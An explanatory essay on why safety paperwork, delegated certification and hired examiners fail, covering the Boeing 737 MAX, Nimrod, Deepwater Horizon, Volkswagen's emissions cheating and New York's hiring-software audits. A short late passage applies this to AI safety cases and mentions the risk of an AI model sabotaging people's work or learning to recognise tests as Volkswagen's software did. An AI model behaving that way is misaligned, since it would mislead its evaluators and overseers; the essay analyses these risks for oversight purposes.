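Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The most detailed account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote the report and its language is harsh, but the joint authorities' team and government auditors agree with it on the main points.

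The MAX was the 12th derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, Boeing had to show that the parts it changed, and any others those changes affected, met the applicable rules, but it did not have to reassess the rest. The FAA also excused Boeing from installing a modern system for alerting the crew to faults, after the company argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive. As with the artificial hip and its 95 predecessors, reviewers handled individual changes well but paid too little attention to their combined effect.

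The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a slightly different position, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. An earlier version, which Boeing built for a military tanker, used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the controls.

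In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said no rule required it to tell the agency.

In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, calling it new could mean a "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA inside the company approved the plan. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training. Southwest Airlines had ordered 200 MAX aircraft, and Boeing had promised it a discount of at least $1 million on each if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving to the MAX.

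At first, MCAS could activate only at high speed in unusual manoeuvres, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS activate at lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could also reset and activate again, so the total movement could exceed 2.5 degrees.

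Boeing had already analysed what would happen if one or more parts failed, and it did not redo the analysis after the change to MCAS. Its functional hazard assessment, which classes each failure by severity, still gave the old limits. Boeing's engineers had also decided that repeated activation of MCAS was no worse than a single activation, and they never analysed how MCAS would respond to a false reading from its sensor.

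About three hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot did.

Boeing did not update the certification plans to reflect the extension of MCAS to low speeds. It says that it told regulators about the change several times and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests, which may well be true. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that what the FAA learned reached separate groups in fragments, so nobody saw the whole system. The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 papers on technical issues with the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS.

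The FAA also gave up its best opportunities to examine MCAS more closely. It had originally kept responsibility for approving two safety analyses that covered the system. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing's staff. A month later it sent the other back for corrections and delegated approval of the corrected version. By then Boeing's staff were responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

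### The assumption about pilots

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat a false activation of MCAS as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, and would respond within four seconds. FAA guidance allowed this assumption, but the joint team found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times. A false sensor reading also set off several other warnings, and Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all of them at once.

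Boeing expected pilots to correct the problem, so it did not class the failure as severe enough to need a second sensor. Its calculation of acceptable risk depended on that expectation, which its own simulator test had cast doubt on.

Boeing's engineers came close to finding the flaw. In December 2015, a Boeing employee who represented the FAA asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble. In June 2016, after MCAS repeatedly opposed a test pilot's adjustments, engineers asked whether this was a safety problem and what would happen if a sensor was faulty. Participants in a review meeting decided that other systems would react more noticeably than MCAS and that MCAS did not need to be redesigned.

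On 28 October 2018, the MCAS software activated by mistake on a Lion Air jet in Indonesia. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

### The FAA's estimate between the crashes

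Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add the runaway stabiliser procedure to the MAX's flight manual. FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft of the order but deleted the reference.

In December 2018 FAA specialists estimated that, without new software, the Boeing 737 MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

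The agency might have found this tolerable because, by a rough calculation, the chance of a crash in the seven months before the fix was only about 2%. If the 15 crashes are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, there is about one for every 10,000 years of flying by a single aircraft, and fewer than 400 aircraft were in service.

But the FAA had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. By then, MCAS was known to have misfired on two flights. One crashed, and the crew of the other needed help from a third pilot. If half of all crews failed, the same calculation gives about a 70% chance of another crash before July.

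On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

Boeing and the FAA followed the certification process for MCAS, and the aircraft was still unsafe. Both reviewed the certification after the first crash, Lion Air's, and neither found a violation of the rules. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general also concluded that they had followed the established process. It added that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after that crash.

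### The 2020 reform law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve any manufacturer employee who acts on the FAA's behalf, and the law bans managers from interfering with that employee's work. The FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it can delegate the review of a critical design feature.

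That last rule addresses the four-second assumption, but it works only if the FAA's checks are independent. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions during the MAX's recertification. The redesigned software did correct the two main faults listed by the FAA (2021): reliance on a single sensor and repeated commands.

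The next serious failure was in manufacturing, which type certification does not cover. On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel so that others could repair rivets, then put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. They had not recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and said the FAA's inspections had failed to deal with repeated problems of this kind. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 a month, and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

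Boeing's staff have regained most of the work that the FAA took from them. The agency stopped letting them issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let them issue certificates for both models in alternate weeks, with government inspectors issuing the rest (FAA, 2025). In July 2026 it restored Boeing's authority to issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026).

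FAA and Boeing inspectors examined similar aircraft from the same factories in alternating weeks, so their findings could be compared. According to Funk, the FAA said the findings were similar. This is better evidence than Boeing's own assurance, but Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing them with its own, and they may have been more careful than they will be later.

Airways points out that the July decision covers the final check of each aircraft, not the approval of designs. Boeing's staff can also still do much of that approval work, because the FAA renewed their general authority for three years in 2025. The law doesn't cap the share of work the FAA can delegate, and the FAA decides what to delegate project by project, within the limits set in 2020.

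### Why regulators delegate, and when it fails

Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work to manufacturers, because the people who know most about a new aircraft usually work for the company building it. Without delegation, the FAA would need many more engineers, and it would have to hire them from the companies it regulates or train them in systems they had never worked on. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that delegating a large share of the work does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays closely involved.

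The FAA did not understand the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software, so it could not judge which parts of the review were safe to hand over to Boeing. Its Boeing office had too few specialists, and some had little experience of the technology they were supervising. They also had to certify some parts of the aircraft themselves while overseeing Boeing's work on the others.

The employees who represented the FAA were also in a difficult position, because they depended on Boeing for their income. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. At least four of the representatives knew about the 10-second simulator result, and the House committee found no sign that any of them passed it on. FAA managers also overruled the agency's own specialists when they objected to the lightning protection on Boeing's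 787.

Ending delegation would not have been enough to prevent the MAX crashes. The FAA kept responsibility for both safety analyses for more than eight months after Boeing made MCAS more powerful, yet its engineers did not discover the danger, partly because Boeing had not updated the documents. They needed a rule that any large change to a system reopens its hazard assessment, direct contact with the Boeing engineers who were asking the right questions, and enough colleagues to take work back from Boeing when its answers were poor. The joint team recommended hiring more experienced engineers so that a staff shortage would no longer determine what the FAA checked itself.

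## When does safety paperwork stop reducing risk?

Boeing completed the required paperwork for the 737 MAX, but the hazard assessment was outdated and described a safer aircraft than the one Boeing was about to sell. Regulators depend on such documents because they cannot watch every design decision. Before several other major accidents, companies also produced the required documents but did not remove the danger.

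### From showing safety to producing documents

The trouble usually starts with a sensible rule that a company must show its product or plant is safe. The company writes a report for the regulator to inspect. Everyone expects the company to carry on operating, so the report's writers assume the system is safe and look for evidence to support this. The company's own engineers are busy, so managers hire consultants, who may never have seen the equipment. The regulator checks that the report covers every required heading, and the people who run the system never read it.

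The result is symbolic compliance, which means meeting the letter of a safety requirement without changing the risk, and it can happen even when everyone is honest.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power explained why inspectors often fail to notice that paperwork has stopped reducing risk. Auditors rarely have the time or knowledge to examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then puts its effort into making that system easy to audit. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke gave the name "fantasy documents" to plans for disasters that planners had little experience of, such as nuclear war and very large oil spills. The planners had little reason to think the plans would work, but the plans reassured the public that somebody had the danger under control.

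In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish activity meant to manage safety, such as writing risk assessments ("safety work"), from the prevention of injury (the "safety of work"). Companies often treat the two as one. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is mainly a performance, which may or may not prevent injuries. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety professionals spent most of their time on administration, demonstrating safety and dealing with colleagues. The professionals found it hard to get physical changes made, and often could not say what a task was for.

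### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers start with a main claim, such as "the risk of fire is acceptable", break it into smaller claims about each hazard, and support each one with tests, calculations or inspections.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe, probably after overflowing during mid-air refuelling. The design flaws had been introduced between about 1969 and 1989. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

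The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry into the loss. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), describes how three organisations managed to complete the safety case without dealing with the fire risk:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. At meetings in 2004, it gave its customer the impression that it had finished.
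- The Ministry of Defence's project team put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read BAE's reports carefully and signed off the work. It later classed the fire hazard as "tolerable".
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, also signed off the work, without having read any of the reports.

All three assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The crews and engineers at its base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

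Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. That is easier to say in hindsight, but BAE had already listed this hazard, so someone only had to follow it up. He wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", write them in-house and give crews and mechanics a major role. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations.

Haddon-Cave pointed out that similar complaints had been made before 2006, at an inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London. A former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

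### Three Mile Island: following the rules

Nuclear operators in the United States had to follow detailed rules rather than write safety cases of this kind, and those rules failed too. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

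The training of operators at Three Mile Island had met the regulator's requirements, but the President's Commission on the accident judged those requirements "shallow", as Time reported in *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. The commission thought people in the industry had come to equate meeting the regulations with being safe. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, where equipment has to respond automatically, and had paid much less attention to small leaks, where the outcome depends on what the operators understand.

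A valve had stuck open in much the same way at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions. No rule required the company to send them, and it had not done so by the time of the accident. The commission recommended strict government standards but added that the industry had to set and police higher standards of its own.

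### The oil-spill plans before Deepwater Horizon

Offshore operators in the United States generally need an approved oil-spill plan before they start work, so plan approval is a form of pre-release review. BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico was 582 pages long. In April 2010, a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. The Associated Press investigation *BP Spill Response Plans Severely Flawed* later found that the plan listed a wildlife expert who had died in 2005 and named walruses, which do not live anywhere near the region, among the Gulf's sensitive species.

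According to *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place*, a report on a congressional hearing, the same small Texas contractor wrote spill response plans for five oil companies. Three of the plans listed the same dead expert, and four mentioned walruses, which don't live in the Gulf of Mexico. Government officials still approved BP's plan, which suggests that nobody read it carefully. The campaign group PEER raised this concern in a press release, *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*

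BP's claims about how much oil it could handle mattered far more than the walruses, which did no harm in themselves. BP's worst case for an exploratory well was up to 250,000 barrels a day, according to Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010), so the company had not underestimated the possible size of a spill. For this well, BP had told the government that it could cope with 162,000 barrels a day, according to The New York Times (2010). The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Oil Spill Discussion in Appendix A* estimates the actual flow at 53,000 to 62,000 barrels a day, yet the well leaked for 87 days. BP's head of communications admitted that "we are inventing new technologies on the go".

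*The Washington Post* reported that BP claimed it could remove almost 500,000 barrels of oil a day. In the first 11 weeks of the spill, its skimming boats collected about 67,000 barrels. A one-day exercise at sea could have revealed a gap that large, but the officials who approved BP's plan were not testing its equipment.

A better spill plan would not have prevented the blowout, which the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced to mistakes by BP and two contractors. The commission also described a "false sense of security" in the industry. If BP had admitted in its plan how little oil it could collect, officials might have asked for more safeguards on the well itself.

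### Should companies have to argue that they are safe?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sets out her main objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). She thinks that even when their authors are careful, safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so. Leveson wants engineers to look for ways the system could cause an accident, and to do so early, while they can still change the design cheaply. An argument written after the design is finished mostly justifies decisions the company has already made.

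Even people who work with safety cases accept much of this. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of the University of York, who support the method, call the risk of bias a credible criticism and admit that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. They reject the idea that companies write them only at the end of development. Good practice is to start the argument early and revise it as the design changes, although the Nimrod safety case was written for an aircraft that had been flying since 1969.

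Some researchers have tried to make safety cases more rigorous by calculating how confident a reader should be in the conclusion. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that these calculations can be trusted. The researchers who propose them usually support them with an example that produces a plausible answer rather than with an experiment.

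The York researchers' best point is that critics should compare safety cases with the alternatives. Three Mile Island relied on a large set of rules instead, and people stopped thinking once they had followed them. Detailed design rules did not stop Boeing's engineers from misjudging MCAS either. Confirmation bias can affect any review in which the people who hold the evidence want approval. A safety case at least sets out the reasoning so that a determined critic can challenge it, although someone has to pay for the critic's work.

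### What happened in the North Sea?

British offshore oil has required safety cases across the whole industry for longer than any other sector except nuclear power. In July 1988, the Piper Alpha platform exploded and 167 people died. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift switched the pump on without knowing this. The platform had a system of written permits to prevent this mistake. Lord Cullen's inquiry found that workers often did not follow it, and that managers assumed it was working because nobody told them otherwise.

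Cullen recommended safety cases, and the government made them compulsory in 1992. Each platform's operator had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show how it controlled them, and get the case accepted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. British waters have not had another platform disaster near that scale. The worst offshore accidents since then have been helicopter crashes, which fall mainly under aviation rules.

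Oil and gas leaks are a better measure than such rare disasters. The HSE recorded more than 100 major or significant leaks a year at the end of the 1990s and 61 in 2008–09, but 85 the year after. The long-term fall is encouraging, but systematic records began only in 1992, as safety cases were coming in, so nobody can compare leaks before and after their introduction. Other things also changed after Piper Alpha. Operators had to install emergency valves on pipelines, and the HSE took over safety from the energy department, which had also promoted oil production.

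The Deepwater Horizon commission found that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. It recommended that the United States adopt something similar to the North Sea safety case. The comparison suggests that regulation or working culture matters a lot, but the effect of safety cases can't be separated from other differences, including how each country counted accidents and what kind of work its crews did. Safety cases probably helped in the North Sea, where inspectors could visit platforms and demand changes, but it is not known how much.

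### The surgical checklist

Medicine has better data on what happens when a promising safety routine becomes compulsory. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. Before the first cut, for example, the team confirms the patient's name and the operation, and checks whether the patient needs antibiotics. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths had fallen by almost half after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. From 2010, Ontario made hospitals report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared patient outcomes at 101 Ontario hospitals over three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted one.

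| | Haynes, eight hospitals | Urbach, 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. If the checklist had cut deaths there by as much as in the first study, about 350 fewer patients would have died in the three months after adoption. The actual difference was about 60, which could be chance.

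One explanation is that staff in Ontario's hospitals ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Haynes's hospitals had volunteered, and local leaders introduced the checklist and trained the staff. Ontario's hospitals were meeting a government requirement, and most reported using the checklist in almost every operation. Those reports may not show whether staff did the checks properly. When Sharon Pickering and colleagues watched 294 operations in five English hospitals, teams attempted the check before the first cut in 87% of operations, but left out some of the information in almost half of those checks. Teams attempted the final check, at the end of the operation, in only 9% of operations.

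The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and staff knew researchers were watching. Ontario's patients were already at lower risk, so the checklist had fewer deaths to prevent. A Norwegian trial, which randomised the order in which surgical departments started using the checklist, gives some support to both explanations. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. A checklist that teams really use can reduce harm, though probably by less than the first study suggested. Ontario's government could not tell from its compliance figures whether teams were really using it.

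### When compulsory planning works

Planning requirements can reduce risk even if nobody has to carry out the plan. By the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to write plans for reducing their use or release of toxic chemicals. Under the Massachusetts law, a factory has to work out where it uses each listed chemical, look for ways to use less and estimate what those changes would cost or save. A certified planner has to approve the plan. The factory keeps it on site, sends the state a summary and updates it every two years, but it does not have to make any of the changes.

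The economist Lori Bennear tested these laws in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), using data on about 31,000 factories across the country. States had adopted their laws at different times and many had none, so Bennear could compare changes at factories that had to plan with changes at factories that did not. The laws reduced toxic releases by roughly 30%.

The effect lasted about six years and then disappeared. Perhaps factories made the cheap improvements first and had few left, or perhaps updating the plan became routine. Factories also reported their own releases, in pounds, so one that replaced a mild chemical with a smaller amount of a more poisonous one would seem to have improved. Even so, a 30% fall is large for a law that required only a plan.

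These plans had advantages that the Nimrod safety case lacked. The law required factories to find improvements, not to prove that they were already safe. An engineer who found a way to use less solvent could save the company money, so managers had a reason to read the plan. Factories also had to report their releases to a public federal register every year, whatever they had written in their plans.

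### Safety cases for AI models

AI developers have started to write similar documents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, proposes that developers use safety cases both to make their own decisions and to justify them to governments. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot risk report arguing that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4 sabotaging people's work. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with the conclusion but criticised parts of the argument. The company that writes such a report usually wants to release the model or has already done so, which makes the confirmation bias that worries Leveson more likely. Developers may also be tempted to argue that a model is "safe anyway" because earlier models have caused no catastrophe. That argument is weaker for AI than it was for the Nimrod, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could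 not. Developers could ask a separate team to argue that the model is dangerous, and give it enough time and access to investigate. They could also involve the engineers who run the model's monitoring, who would notice if the report described safeguards that were not switched on.

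## What happens when companies choose the examiner or know the test?

In most markets, the company hires its outside examiner. Such an examiner should be harder to satisfy than the company's own staff, but one who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The Boeing employees who represented the FAA had a similar conflict of interest. Even an independent examiner can miss problems if the company knows exactly how the test works, because the company can design a product that does well on the test but badly everywhere else.

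### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on hired examiners comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of its most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and send a report to the state regulator. The scheme looked strict on paper, because the regulator certified the auditors and could decertify any who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

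But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000. Auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

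In 2009, the economists and the regulator began a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half to a new system that changed several things at once.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
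| Re-checks | None announced | Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning the plant |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

To find out how honest the ordinary audits were, the researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants were within the limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one that passes but isn't suspiciously low.

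About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average difference depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect by a third to a half, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

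This experiment measured the effect on pollution itself, while the Kenyan trial could measure only compliance with a checklist. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300 per plant.

### Why did more inspections do so little?

The same economists also tested whether more visits from the regulator's own inspectors would cut pollution. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), they doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Although the plants did not choose these inspectors, compliance rose only slightly.

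Inspectors normally focused on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Those plants could have ten inspections a year, while half of all plants had fewer than one. The experiment assigned extra inspections regardless of how dirty a plant was, so they were less likely to catch the extreme polluters that the regulator punished. In a simulation based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. An earlier version of the study, a 2014 working paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, estimated that the average inspection cost a plant in the extra-inspection group about half as much as one in the comparison group.

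Random inspections worked better in California, where they reduced injuries in the trial described earlier. Californian inspectors work for the state and normally arrive unannounced. Levine told Congress that their visits did not detectably harm firms' survival, credit ratings or wages, and that workplace inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. The savings estimate extrapolates well beyond the firms in the trial.

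Two differences probably explain much of the contrast. California randomly selected firms only from dangerous industries, so its inspections were already partly targeted. American employers also pay for injuries through their insurance premiums, so fixing a hazard often saves them money. When a Gujarati factory dumps dye in a river, the harm falls on people downstream, so the factory has little reason to stop unless it expects a penalty.

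Better targeting could help in America too. Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to about twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections. But inspectors who visit only the sites they already suspect learn nothing about the others. Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarati regulator had poor information on how much each plant polluted, so some random visits would still help it find dirty plants it didn't suspect.

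### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted selling diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. In the test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. The software checked the car's speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running, and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. If these matched a test, the car cleaned its exhaust properly. On the road it cleaned its exhaust much less, which reduced fuel use and wear. It then emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

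Examiners with more independence would not have caught this using the same test. In a 2013 study that cost less than $100,000, researchers at West Virginia University tested two Volkswagens for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group. Both cars passed in the laboratory of California's air regulator. The researchers then drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable analysers on board, taking one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed near or below the limit, so clean diesels were possible.

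Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled almost 500,000 American cars for a software update that made little difference. Pre-market approval had failed to detect the cheating for years, but regulators finally got the company to confess by threatening to withhold approval for its 2016 diesels. The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

In 1998, years before the Volkswagen case, seven makers of lorry engines settled American claims that their software turned down exhaust controls at steady motorway speeds. The settlement helped fund portable testing equipment, some of it at West Virginia University. Regulators then introduced road testing for lorries but kept relying on laboratory tests for cars. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a test, but AI models can learn to recognise one without anyone intending it.

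### Europe's gap between the laboratory and the road

European carmakers could choose which country's authority approved a model, and that approval was valid across the EU. They also paid the company that ran the tests. They knew the test would be a gentle 20-minute drive in a warm laboratory, and they could tape over the gaps around the doors, pump up the tyres and submit the lightest version of the car. Software in many diesels reduced exhaust cleaning in cold weather, which the makers said protected the engine. The EU's highest court later ruled that such software was generally illegal.

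Between 2000 and 2014, the EU cut its limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars by 84%, from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometre. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that emissions on the road fell by only about 40%. When the British government tested 37 popular diesel models in 2016, the newest averaged about 500 milligrams per kilometre on the road, six times the limit. The government found no sign that makers other than the Volkswagen group were using software to recognise the test.

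Official figures for carbon dioxide became less reliable too. The ICCT estimates that new cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001 and 42% more in 2015. Over the same period, governments increasingly based car taxes on the laboratory figure, and the EU began fining carmakers whose new cars' average emissions exceeded a target. As more money came to depend on the laboratory figure, carmakers put more effort into lowering it.

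Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads with a portable exhaust analyser. Traffic, weather and the route vary, so a carmaker cannot tune the engine to one pattern of speeds. The rules at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, then 1.43 times for new models from 2020. Roadside measurements of exhaust from passing cars suggest that diesels approved under the road test emit well under half as much as those approved just before it.

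The test probably caused much of the improvement, because carmakers had failed to make similar progress under the laboratory limits alone. But the scandal had also made them afraid of prosecution, and several cities were threatening to ban older diesels. Carmakers can still design for the test's conditions, which include a set range of temperatures and a cap on hard acceleration. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale and fine their makers up to €30,000 per car.

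The road test sets no limit for carbon dioxide. A more realistic laboratory test narrowed the gap between official and actual emissions, and new cars now record their fuel use. In 2024 the Commission reported that petrol cars emitted about 24% more carbon dioxide than their official figure and diesels 18% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted three and a half times their official figure, mainly because owners charged them far less often than the official calculation assumed, which no test of the car alone could have revealed.

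### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain AI hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

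The main measure is the impact ratio. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to have the software audited before they use it but sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software.

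Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as a keen applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers software only if it largely determines a decision, for example when the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Each employer judges this for itself, so two employers using the same program can reach opposite conclusions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

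The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would have ratios below that level. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues knew of one employer that had published ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took the audit down.

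Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits from the law's first 16 months and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and is included in the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

Even a good ratio may not show that the software treats groups equally. Some auditors tested the software on randomly generated applicant scores, which can't show how it treats real people. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the software selects 45 of 100 women and 50% of men, giving a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women and the software rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. Under extreme assumptions like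 these, 70% of the ratios Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants instead resembled the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

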